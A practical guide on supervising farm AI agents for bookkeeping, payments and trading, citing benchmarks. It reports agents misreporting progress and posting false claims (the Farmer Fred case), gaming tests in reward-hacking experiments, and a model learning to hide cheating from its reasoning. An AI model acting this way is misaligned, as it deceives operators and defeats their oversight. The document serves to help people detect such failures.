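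*Staying on Task* (2026) describes a third way for errors to spread. In its example, an imaginary agent matches 20,000 invoice lines to purchase orders. If the agent skips one invoice, it can attach every later decision to the wrong record, and you can't tell from the final total where it went wrong.

The closest test to months of real bookkeeping is AccountingBench, in which the research group Penrose had AI models close a real software company's books using a year of its financial data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models failed. Those models were from 2025. Newer tests on single tasks show more precisely what goes wrong.

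*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 month-end tasks written by experienced accountants, such as matching two sets of records or entering suppliers' bills. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. The companies in the tasks were more complicated than a family farm, and developers have released stronger models since July. On basic work, general models were already approaching human performance in January, according to *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a company that sells a competing system. Farmers make bookkeeping mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the farmer's own past books.

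A surprisingly large share of AI bookkeeping errors comes from adding up. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. DeepSeek Chat got only 7%, but when an ordinary program added up the model's own entries, 47% came out right. The models also had trouble matching entries to documents. For one model, 52% of the entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents.

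The researchers then had a program tell the models where their totals disagreed with their entries. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting documents that contradicted each other. An agent pushed to make the books balance may stop reporting contradictions that should keep them from balancing. The operator should therefore forbid "balancing entries", which make two totals agree without explaining why they differed.

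Better models reduce some kinds of error more than others. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, the strongest agents made far fewer technical errors than weaker ones, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgement. These errors are also harder for a farmer to notice, because a misread invoice still produces a neat entry.

Fixed rules can do much of the checking. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the tax records of invented Brazilian companies, then priced each missed error by the fine it risked and each false accusation by the hours it wasted. The best agent's mistakes cost between 5,699 and 6,447 reais per company, depending on the quality of the scanned documents, while those of a good set of fixed rules cost between 108 and 4,937. Using an AI model only to read the scanned pages, and rules to check them,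 also cost less than letting an agent add its own findings to those of the rules. The test favours rules because its designers knew what kinds of error they had planted, but farms also have well-known errors, such as duplicate bills and missing delivery notes. It is sensible for the agent to read invoices and suggest categories, while ordinary accounting software adds up the figures and looks for duplicates.

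### Limits at the bank

The operator of the example farm already approves every payment. The bank's limits protect her in the weeks when she approves without reading. She sets them up in this order:

1. She opens a separate account for bills, with no overdraft and no access to the farm's other accounts. It holds €2,500, about a week's bills.
2. She gives the bank a list of allowed payees. The list consists of account numbers, because a forger can easily copy a name. The agent can suggest a new payee but cannot add one.
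3. She caps payments at €1,500 each and €2,500 a week.
4. If a supplier's bank details change, she rings the supplier before changing the list. She uses a number from her own records, never one from the message about the change. A call from the supplier does not count, even if she knows the voice.

She tops up the account by hand, after checking the past week's payments. If the top-up were automatic, the agent could lose €2,500 every week. In two weeks that would reach €5,000, the loss she decided the farm could not easily bear.

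Not every bank offers all these limits to small customers. If hers cannot restrict payees, the agent should only prepare payments, and she should release each one in the bank's own app. The app is the best place to approve payments anyway, because it shows the account number the money will go to, which the agent's message may get wrong. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to warn customers when a payee's name does not match the account number. She should make sure that this warning reaches her and that the agent cannot dismiss it.

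Her bank probably won't notice much else. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a payment by an agent comes from the party that is supposed to be using the login or card, so identity checks do not help. Dishonest sellers can now try old tricks such as overcharging and duplicate billing on automated buyers at great speed. The bank may also treat a payment as authorised if the agent made it with a login she provided, which would make the money harder to get back.

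### The weekly match

The bank's limits cap a loss but cannot tell a good bill from a bad one. For that, the operator compares the bank statement, the invoices and the stock once a week:

1. She downloads the statement from the bank herself. Every payment, and every bill waiting for her approval, needs one invoice and one delivery note or a job she remembers.
2. She looks for delivery notes without an invoice, in case the agent has dropped one.
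3. She looks in the feed bin and the diesel tank and compares them with what the records show.
4. She compares the bank balance with the balance in the books. If they differ, the agent lists the difference and leaves it open until she knows the cause.
5. She picks three entries at random and checks each against the original document.

The third step is the hardest for an agent or a forger to interfere with, because neither can change how much feed is in the bin.

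Three entries a week is 156 a year, or about 22% of the farm's 720 transactions. The random check will miss most one-off mistakes but is much better at finding repeated ones. If the agent misfiles the robot's service bill every month, she has about an even chance of checking one of those entries within three months, and a 95% chance by the end of the year.

### One week on the example farm

By Friday, the agent has prepared these payments:

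| Bill | Amount | What the operator finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | €480 | Delivery note, full tank | Pay |
| Concentrate, 3.64 tonnes | €1,274 | Delivery note from Tuesday | Pay |
| Vet's visit | €150 | She was there | Pay |
| Insemination | €90 | Entry in the breeding record | Pay |
| Concentrate, 3.64 tonnes | €1,274 | No second delivery note | Refuse |
| Robot service, new bank details | €1,180 | The technician did come | Ring the dealer |

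The second feed bill is a duplicate. The merchant emailed the invoice on Wednesday and also sent a paper copy, which the operator photographed for the agent. The agent misread invoice number 4471 as 4417, so the software did not recognise the duplicate. The merchant is on the list of payees and the amount is under the single-payment cap, so the bank would object only because the two feed bills together come to €2,548, just over the weekly cap.

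The farmer checks the feed bin to find out whether one load was delivered or two. Last Friday it held 2,500 kg. The cows eat 520 kg a day, or 3,640 kg a week, and Tuesday's lorry brought the same amount. The bin should therefore hold 2,500 kg again after one delivery, or 6,140 kg after two. She sees about two and a half tonnes, so only one load came. She then adds a rule to the accounting software that flags any two bills from one supplier for the same amount within 60 days. The rule will also flag the vet's bills, which are €150 for every visit, so it should prompt a question rather than block the payment.

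The bill for servicing the robot is a forgery. Somebody has got into the dealer's email, copied a genuine invoice and changed only the account number, so the job, date and amount are all correct. The bank refuses the payment because the account is not on the approved list. The agent then sends the operator a polite message saying that the dealer has changed banks and asking her to add the new account. The danger is that she will agree, because the request is reasonable and the robot did need its service. She rings the dealer on the number from the sheet by the barn door. The dealer has not changed banks and did not know that anybody had been reading its email.

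She still owes the dealer €1,180. The four genuine bills come to €1,994, so paying the dealer as well would exceed the weekly cap. She postpones that payment until next Friday, when the account will be full again.

If she had approved all six payments without reading them, the list of payees would have stopped the forgery. The weekly cap would have stopped one of the two feed payments, but only by €48. If each feed bill had been €30 smaller, the bank could have paid both and then refused genuine bills. In that case, the merchant would probably have credited the overpayment. If she had added the forger's account to the list, she would have been much less likely to recover the €1,180.

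The match and the phone call take half an hour each Friday, worth €12.50, or €650 a year. Stopping one forged bill of this size saves enough to cover the cost of almost two years of these checks. She also notes the misread invoice number. If the agent misreads another photograph this month, she will ask the merchant to stop sending paper copies.

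## Supervising an agent that buys, sells and hires

Matching bills to delivery notes catches a bad purchase only after the farm has made it. By then the wrong seed may be in the ground, or the contractor may have gone to another farm. A farmer whose agent buys, sells or hires has to check its work earlier, while the agent is still dealing with the other party.

There is little evidence on agents that buy, sell and hire. One agent has tried to get people it contacted by email to grow a crop, and part of its log is public. The other evidence comes from experiments in which agents traded with each other in simulated markets. The log shows real mistakes but covers only one project, and the experiments involved no farmers, so neither shows how often such agents fail on farms.

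### What makes supply tasks different

The season sets many of a farm's deadlines. According to Iowa Farm Bureau's *Summer gold*, sweet corn takes 60 to 90 days to mature, and one family of growers tries not to keep picked corn for more than a day. They donate unsold corn to a food bank or feed it to livestock. If an agent takes three weeks too long to find a field, it can't make up the time by working faster in July. Dairy farmers have the same problem with silage, because everyone in the district wants the contractor in the same dry week.

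Other people also have reasons to mislead the agent. A faulty barn sensor gives wrong readings by accident, but a dealer may describe mouldy hay as sound to make a sale.

The result of a supply task usually happens away from the computer. An agent can reopen a file to check a change it made, but when it orders seed, it only gets a message that the seed is on its way. Somebody has to go and check that the seed arrived.

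### The case of Farmer Fred

Farmer Fred is an agent that runs on Claude. Seth Goldstein, an entrepreneur and investor, set it up on 22 January 2026 after Fred Wilson argued to him that AI could write code but not affect the physical world. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) describes the project as it stood in the spring. The agent was to find farmers, truckers and market staff to sell sweet corn at a New York market by 2 August. Joseph Nelson, of the computer vision company Roboflow, and his nephew Dan Nelson, who works the family farm in Iowa, had joined Goldstein. The agent had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, run more than a hundred routine checks, and spent $12.99 on a web address. The seeds were in the ground after a month of delay.

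The agent checks its messages and tasks about every six hours and publishes a log. According to the log, Dan Nelson finished planting on 22 May and asked about the monitoring equipment for the field. From 8 June to just after midnight on 16 June, the log has 35 entries, 28 of them for completed checks. All 28 mention Nelson's message, and most mark it as urgent or the top priority. Their action counts add up to about 100, but each entry ends with "Executed: none".

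Four of these checks also recorded that the agent needed approval, and two included a plan to take the matter to a "governance council". No later entry records an approval, a refusal or a reply from the council. At noon on 13 June, an entry recorded that the agent's own actions were not resolving the issue. The next entry, six hours later, began "No new actions needed today" and described the agent as waiting for an answer from Nelson, although Nelson had asked the question.

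Meanwhile, the agent was telling the public that nobody had planted anything yet, although according to its own log Nelson had finished planting about three weeks earlier. On 10 June, it posted that it was time to put seeds in the ground. On 12 June, it wrote that it had been walking the plot every morning and that the seeds were in its truck, though it has no truck. On 14 June, it wrote that the pasture was "about to become a corn field".

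We can't conclude from the log that Nelson went without an answer. The log doesn't define "Executed", which may leave out some kinds of action, and it is unclear whether he wrote many times or the agent kept rereading one email. Goldstein or Joseph Nelson could also have phoned him. Both were copied on every email the agent sent to Xu, so they were following at least some of its work.

There seems to be no public report of a harvest. The market date was already doubtful, because an 80-day variety planted on 22 May would be ready around 10 August, eight days late.

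### How each failure shows in a log

The agent's main failure was stating an intention and not acting on it. In a log, this looks like diligence, because in each entry the agent names the right problem and gives a sensible reason for putting it first. A farmer can spot the failure by looking for a task that appears in three entries in a row with no result, such as a sent email, an order number or a reply. Xu met the same failure when her email appeared on the agent's website. The agent promised three times to remove it, but traces of her contact details remained. A farmer who gets such a promise from her agent should check the website herself.

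The agent also misreported how long the message had waited. In four checks on 12 June, it reported delays of more than five, six, seven and eight days, although only 18 hours passed between the first check and the last. It may have counted each check as a day. An operator should calculate the delay from the date on the original message.

In three of the 35 entries, the software skipped the AI model because nothing had changed since the last check. That saves money, but an unanswered question becomes more urgent the longer nothing changes. A simple timer, separate from the agent, could send the operator any message from a known supplier or contractor that has gone unanswered for 24 hours.

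If an agent's request for approval reaches nobody, the log shows the request but no decision. The agent may have logged the request without sending it. During the trial month, the operator can test this by telling the agent to ask her to approve something harmless and seeing whether her phone rings.

Spam caused a subtler problem by taking up much of the agent's attention. The inbox was full of casino offers and fake payment notices, and most checks included a plan to filter them, though the agent still picked out Nelson's email every time. The log had 26 "actionable" emails on 8 June and 25 on 16 June, and the list of pending tasks grew from 12 to 13. An agent that keeps reporting progress on a backlog isn't clearing it if the number of items hardly changes. A farm can avoid most of this by giving its suppliers, contractors and buyers an unpublished email address, and letting the agent take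 orders and delivery dates only from senders on a list.

False public statements are the hardest of these failures to find in a log, because each post looks fine until somebody compares it with the farm's records or with other posts. On 8 June, the agent posted that the soil had reached 65°F that morning, and on 12 June it posted that the soil had reached 55°F the day before. A separate routine may have written the posts without reading the planting record, but this can't be confirmed from the log. If a farm sells at the gate, a false post can bring customers out for corn that isn't ripe, and a false claim that food is organic can break the law. The agent should therefore only draft public statements, and the operator should post them.

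### When the other party deceives the agent

Much of an agent's information about the world outside the farm is text that somebody else wrote. Stahl (2026), a crops educator at University of Minnesota Extension, received an email asking "Is any of this true" about a YouTube video that made sensational claims about research supposedly done at one of the university's centres. She did not recognise the research, so she checked with the colleague the video cited. An agent choosing seed could read a transcript of such a video and treat it as a university trial. The agent should do what the person who emailed Stahl did and ask the source named in the claim, using contact details from somewhere else.

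Deceptive sellers will probably rely on ordinary tricks. A dealer may write that these are the last 20 bales at this price and that he needs an answer within the hour. An agent told to save money has a reason to accept, and the operator may be on the tractor and unable to review the offer. She can tell the agent to complete all the farm's checks whatever deadline the other side sets, though she will lose a few real bargains.

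Persistence is another trick that works better on agents than on people. A farmer who has refused a discount four times gets annoyed at the fifth request, but an agent may answer it as politely as the first. Customers of Anthropic's office shop talked its agent into many discounts. If the agent cannot change the minimum price, buyers cannot get below it by asking repeatedly.

Honest people who deal with an agent also need protection from its mistakes. Farmer Fred recommended a soil treatment to a possible adviser, who sensibly wanted Goldstein to call him personally to confirm it. A farm's agent should state in every message that it is an agent and give the operator's phone number, so that a contractor can call her before following an odd instruction.

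### Agents that trade with each other

A farm's agent will increasingly deal with other agents. In AgWired's *How AI is Transforming Agriculture* (2026), the chief technology officer of Land O'Lakes, a large American farmer-owned cooperative, says AI is already changing workflows and decisions across the supply chain. Companies of that size are the most likely to try using software to bargain with farmers, though this statement doesn't mean that is happening yet.

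In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study such dealings. Some agents represented customers, and others represented invented contractors and Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask their agents questions, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search showed them the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

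Because of that bias, a farmer who reads a buyer's request after the evening milking may lose to a worse offer that arrived within seconds. Her own agent can reply at once with what she has for sale, her asking price and when she will confirm. When she is hiring a silage contractor, her agent may take the first quote, so she should have it collect quotes until a set time and then put them side by side. Limiting the search to a short list of contractors she already knows also avoids the trouble the models had in large markets.

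In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them, but took 2.98 rounds on average where game theory predicted 1.25. Because the experiment counted delay as a cost, the extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the maximum the two sides could have gained together.

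Suppose the operator of the example farm would accept €1,400 for a heifer and a dealer would pay up to €1,600. A deal at any price in between makes them €200 better off in total, and delay on that scale would waste €42 to €68 of that gain. In practice she would lose less, since a heifer, unlike sweet corn, is worth nearly as much tomorrow as today.

How the two sides split the gain depended mostly on how patient each agent was told to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation the researchers could explain. A large buyer can tell its agent to be patient at no cost, and can usually afford to wait. A farmer can't simply copy the buyer's setting, because the best setting varied with the model and with whether the agent was buying or selling.

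Agents also misjudge their own bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested negotiations in which one side had more bargaining power, such as a good alternative offer or plenty of time. The models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, and in most comparisons a strong seller got the same median price as a weak one. These were models of the GPT-4.1 generation, and current ones may do better. Still, an operator with two dealers after the same heifer should raise the lowest price her agent may accept, rather than expect it to recognize that it can hold out for more.

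Whether a large buyer has an advantage depends partly on whose agent is better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that people with a less capable agent lose significant amounts of money against a stronger one. A large buyer can pay for the strongest model and for staff to tune it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) is more reassuring. It had agents bargain when neither knew the other's price limit, or when one side knew more. The better-informed agents did not exploit their advantage in the way game theory predicts they would. A small seller cannot rely on this, because a company can instruct its agent to bargain harder.

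Agents could also help small farms. Bansal and colleagues point out that customers often have to call a business to learn what it can really offer. A farmer working alone rarely has time to call ten hay dealers, but an agent can write to all ten while she milks. It is safest for the agent to gather the offers and the farmer to make the deal.

### Rules for buying, selling and hiring

The operator of the example farm uses these rules:

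1. **Reorders have fixed limits.** The agent may reorder only products the farm already uses, from suppliers it already has, up to a set amount and price. It may have only one open order for each product. She makes these hard limits by asking each supplier to put them on the farm's account and to ring her about anything larger.
2. **An order counts as placed only when the other party has confirmed it.** The confirmation must repeat the product, quantity, price and date. The agent compares each of these with the order and reports any difference the same day.
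3. **Somebody compares what arrives with what the supplier promised.** She does this at the lorry or in the field. The agent keeps the tally, so that after 20 deliveries she knows how often each supplier is late or short.
4. **The operator signs every sale.** In many countries, an exchange of emails can be a binding contract. The agent's messages to buyers therefore state that no sale is final until she has signed.
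5. **She speaks to anyone who will work on the farm.** The agent can collect quotes and suggest dates, but she hires the contractor. She rings him the evening before to agree on the field, the gate, the time and any overhead power lines.

The second rule would have exposed Farmer Fred's problem within days. Its log had nowhere to record the other party's reply, so an unanswered message looked much the same as one somebody was handling.

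### A feed order on the example farm

Last Friday at eight in the morning, the feed bin held 2,500 kg of concentrate. The cows eat 520 kg a day, so only 420 kg is left when the weekly lorry delivers 3,640 kg on Tuesday morning. That is enough for about 19 hours, so the cows would run out of concentrate if the lorry came a day late, which has never happened.

The operator wants three more days of feed in reserve, or 1,560 kg. Adding it all to one weekly order would bring the bill to €1,820, and the bank blocks payments above €1,500. She has the agent add one day's feed to each of the next three weekly orders instead, which makes each order 4,160 kg. She caps orders at that weight and the price at €360 a tonne, so no order can cost more than €1,498.

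On Friday the agent orders 4,160 kg for Tuesday. The merchant confirms the product, quantity and price, but gives Thursday as the delivery day because the mill is closed for repairs. The bin will be empty by about half past three on Wednesday morning, so a Thursday delivery would leave the cows without concentrate for more than a day. An agent that looked only for the word "confirmed" would file the order as done. This agent reports the changed date to the operator, who rings the merchant and gets him to agree to deliver on Monday.

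On Monday she reads the product name on the delivery note before the driver unloads, because nobody can separate two feeds once they are mixed in the bin. Then she looks at the weight.

| | Ordered | Confirmed | Delivered | Invoiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Usual concentrate | Usual concentrate | Usual concentrate | Usual concentrate |
| Quantity | 4,160 kg | 4,160 kg | 3,640 kg | 4,160 kg |
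| Day | Tuesday | Thursday | Monday, after her call | |
| Price at €350 a tonne | €1,456 | €1,456 | €1,274 | €1,456 |

The mill has loaded the usual amount out of habit but billed her for the larger amount. The bin now holds 4,580 kg instead of 5,100 kg. She could easily miss that difference by eye, so the weighbridge ticket is better evidence. She asks for a corrected invoice and holds the payment until it comes.

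The missing 520 kg would have been the first day of her reserve. Without it, the bin will be down to 420 kg again on Tuesday of next week, and she still needs three larger deliveries. Friday's check of bills against delivery notes would also have caught the €182 overcharge, but by then the cows would have missed a day's concentrate.

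## Testing the agent and guarding against over-reliance

The operator of the example farm caught the mill's short delivery because she read the weighbridge ticket. If the next 50 tickets all match their orders, she will be tempted to stop reading them. Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance justifies, and so missing its errors. Unlike alarm fatigue, which grows when a system is often wrong, over-reliance grows when the system is nearly always right.

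Researchers do not seem to have tested whether farmers over-rely on AI agents. The evidence on people comes from studies of flight simulators, a tractor simulator, recruiters and hospital doctors, and from interviews with farmers who use robots and sensors. The evidence on agents comes mostly from programming tasks. Farmers probably also tend to stop checking, because people in such different jobs do, but the percentages from these studies may not apply to farms.

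### How over-reliance arises

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can make the remaining human job harder. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it more reliably than people, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But nobody can watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. People also lose skills they don't use, so whoever takes over is out of practice just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

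*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes an experiment in which volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. Volunteers did well with either system when watching the gauges was their only job, but a farmer who works alone nearly always has another job to do.

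Automation does not always dull attention, though. In a 2015 study by Behzad Bashiri and Danny Mann of the University of Manitoba, students with tractor-driving experience drove a simulated tractor and air seeder. They reacted faster and made fewer mistakes as the researchers automated more of the work, perhaps because they had more attention to spare. But a simulator session is too short for drivers to get out of practice. Tractor drivers also sit at the controls, whereas a farmer may be feeding calves while an agent works.

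A better AI system can lead to worse decisions. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with AI help. Recruiters who got a very good AI judged the applications less accurately than those who got a weaker one, apparently because they made less effort. Anthropic's paid testers also caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on.

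### Whether farmers lose their eye for stock

The clearest measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. Something else may have changed in the hospitals at the same time, but the drop is large for a few months.

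A farmer with a milking robot may lose less skill, because the robot's software gives her a cow's number and she still has to find the illness herself. Lundström found that farmers learn to read the data as a new kind of evidence about the animal, which she calls an "enhanced professional vision". Experienced farmers combine the data with direct contact with the cow.

Most of the farmers Nettle and Ingram interviewed also thought technology had added to their skills. An organic crop grower said it had "built on knowledge" rather than eroded it. A dairy farmer said the alerts made better use of skill by directing it to the right cow. A sheep farmer used the data only as a backup and could have gone back to pen and paper. But some saw a risk in relying too much on systems that can fail. Others said the technology helped people with less experience, and one dairy farmer said "sometimes it takes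 away the thinking". That helps a new employee at first, but she may never learn to do the thinking herself.

None of these farmers had their skills tested, and people don't always notice when they are getting worse at something. Many had also started with an interest in computers. The robot owners in the large Finnish survey had all worked with conventional milking, so they learned to recognise a sick cow before they had a robot. Someone who takes over a farm in 2035 may have learned entirely from the software's lists, so a newcomer should spend her first months examining cows herself before she looks at what the software found.

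The evidence suggests that farmers' skills change more than they disappear, as long as farmers keep using the old ones. Checking the animals before the screen on the daily round keeps livestock skills in use, and office work needs a similar habit.

### Sampling what the agent dismissed

Relying on an agent is a mistake only if the agent is unreliable, so the operator needs to know roughly how often it is wrong. She will see the alerts, bills and emails it passes on, so she is most likely to miss errors in what it dismissed, such as a held-back alert, a bill rejected as a duplicate or a contractor's email filed as spam.

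On the example farm, the agent holds back about five mastitis alerts a day, or 35 a week. Each week the operator picks ten of these cows by drawing numbers from a hat, and checks them. She must not let the agent choose them. She should also examine any other cow she suspects has mastitis, but record the result separately, because adding suspicious cases to the random sample would make the agent look worse than it is.

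If a share *p* of the dismissals is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time.

Sixty clean checks, which take six weeks, show only that the error rate is below about 5%. At 5%, the agent would still wrongly dismiss nearly two of the 35 alerts each week. To show that the rate is below 1%, she would need 300 clean checks, which would take more than half a year.

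Checking a small sample is a better way to detect a poor agent than to confirm that an agent is good. This table gives the chance of finding at least one wrong dismissal with ten checks a week.

| Share of dismissals that are wrong | In the first week | Within four weeks | Within twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |

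The operator can also check a sample of dismissed alerts to find differences between agents that the alert list doesn't show. An agent that wrongly dismisses 10% of true mastitis alerts and one that dismisses 30% can produce lists of nearly the same length. But about 2.8% of the better agent's dismissals are wrong, compared with 7.9% of the worse agent's. In 120 checks, the operator would find about three mistakes by the better agent and nine or ten by the worse one.

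She should decide in advance how many mistakes are too many, because each one is easy to explain away as it comes. Suppose she switches off the filter if she finds three wrong dismissals in the first 60 checks. She would then switch off the worse agent about six times in seven and the better one about one time in four. Switching off the better one does little harm, since she can start again with a stricter setting.

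At five minutes a cow, ten checks a week take 50 minutes, or about seven minutes a day. The filter saves up to 27 minutes a day by removing five or six cows from the list, so it is still worth having if she would otherwise examine them all.

### Planting known cases

A planted case is a test for which the operator already knows the right response. It can reveal a fault the same day, while random checks may take weeks. It can also test the whole system at once. Lee and colleagues argue that a sensor system's reliability depends on its sensing, communication, analysis and display, but a vendor's accuracy figure may cover only the analysis. When the operator hangs a collar on a nail and waits for the alert, she tests everything from the battery to her phone.

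She could build up a set of 20 cases like these:

| Planted case | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the days before a cow fell ill last spring | Put her on the list | The agent misses early signs or no longer receives that sensor's data |
| Readings from a cow that stayed healthy | Leave her off | It flags too much |
| A paid bill with two digits of its number swapped | Hold it as a possible duplicate | It compares only invoice numbers |
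| A delivery note for 300 kg less than the order | Report the difference | It treats any delivery note as proof |
| A form with a compulsory box and no information to fill it | Leave it blank and ask | It makes up answers |

The test set needs healthy cows and ordinary bills as well as problems, because otherwise an agent that objected to everything would get full marks. The operator keeps the right answers on paper, where the agent can't read them. She mixes the cases into ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test may take more care than usual. She also runs each case more than once, because a single right answer may be luck. To keep planted bills from reaching the bank, she uses a copy of the accounts or makes sure the payee is not on the approved list.

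The form with the unanswerable box is based on a method that programmers use to test for cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated to pass.

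When the instructions added that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. On a farm, an instruction such as "we pay any bill that matches a delivery note" could similarly encourage an agent to make the bill match. An instruction such as "If a bill doesn't match, leave it open and tell me" is safer.

If the agent passes all 20 cases, the same 3/*n* calculation only shows that its error rate is below about 15%, and that assumes the cases resemble its normal work. Planted cases help reveal when something has broken, but the random sample is a better guide to everyday errors.

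### Repeating the tests after an update

A new model or a changed setting can make old results useless because they came from a different agent, so the operator should start a new tally after each update. If the vendor updates the agent every month, she can make only about 43 random checks between updates. Even if she finds no errors, she can't show that the error rate is below about 7%.

The planted cases therefore matter most in the first days after an update. Before the agent goes back to acting without approval, the operator runs all 20 and compares each answer with the previous version's. Comparing only the total scores could miss a change for the worse, because an old version that failed on two bills and a new one that fails on two sick cows would both score 18 out of 20.

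The operator can ask for the daily log to include the model's name and version, so that she notices any change the vendor has not announced. She should also run the planted cases once a month, even if nothing seems to have changed. An agent can get worse even when its software stays the same, because sensors drift, collars loosen and a supplier may redesign its invoices.

### Doing one task by hand each week

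Bainbridge suggested letting operators control an industrial plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A farmer can similarly do some of the agent's work herself for half an hour a week. She finishes her own version before looking at the agent's, because otherwise she would mostly be checking whether its answer seemed reasonable.

| Week | Task by hand | What she compares it with |
|---|---|---|
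| 1 | Rank the robot's full list of mastitis alerts | The agent's shorter list |
| 2 | Work out one group's ration from yields and feed prices | The ration the agent chose |
| 3 | Enter the week's bills and assign each to a category | The agent's entries |
| 4 | Measure the feed in the bin and write the next order | The agent's order |

When the farmer's version differs from the agent's, she finds out which was right. Sometimes the agent will be right, and she will learn something about rations or bookkeeping. If she can no longer explain how she would choose a ration, she has found a weakness in the farm's fallback that she can fix before an internet outage.

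She should also note how long each task takes. If the bills took 30 minutes in January and 50 in June, she is probably getting out of practice, or the accounts have become harder to follow. At €25 an hour, the weekly half-hour of practice costs €650 a year, and not every skill is worth that. Few farmers need to practise adding up columns of figures, and the operator can drop any task that somebody else could easily do in an emergency.

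### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it did something takes less time than any of these tests, but the answer may leave out factors that affected its decision. A model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it decided.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out Google's approach to safety for a new model, gives an example of how this can go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally penalised signs of cheating in the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from the model's safety card. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by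 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the training system had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, so the penalty seems to have taught it to stop mentioning the cheating. Vaid cites an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and produced reasoning that concealed it.

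Even at the end of Google's run, most of the model's cheating appeared in its reasoning, so an agent's reasoning is worth reading. If it shows that the agent guessed a field's area, the operator should believe it. But she should not assume that all is well because the reasoning shows no problem. Most farmers will see only a summary, which can leave out even more than the reasoning did.

A better way to test an explanation is to change one fact. Suppose the agent reports that it held back an alert about cow 23 because her milk readings had returned to normal. The operator can give it the same case with readings that are still abnormal. If it holds back the alert again, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. Vaid used the same approach. Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the system had accepted it, but Vaid got stronger evidence by changing only the label on the cheat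 and counting how many agents copied it.

The operator should also find out whether ordinary software or the AI model writes the log. Software can automatically record each message sent and each setting changed, which is much better evidence than an account the model writes afterwards. The feeder's record of the ration and the bank's record of the payment are better still, because the agent doesn't write them.

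### Whether a second AI can do the checking

A farmer short of time may want to hand the checking to another AI, and this works well for some checks. Anthropic's automated check caught most of the planted commands that its human testers let through. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read each program approved only 1 of 172 cheats. In both cases, the checker had a narrow question to answer and could see the work itself. A farmer could have a second AI compare the original invoice and delivery note. It should not work from the first agent's summary, which may contain the mistake.

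Whether a whole system is safe is a much broader question. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating just 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

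Teams of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built programs whose sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A vendor's assurance that its product runs on a well-behaved model is therefore weak evidence about how several agents will behave together, and the operator should test the product as it will run on her farm.

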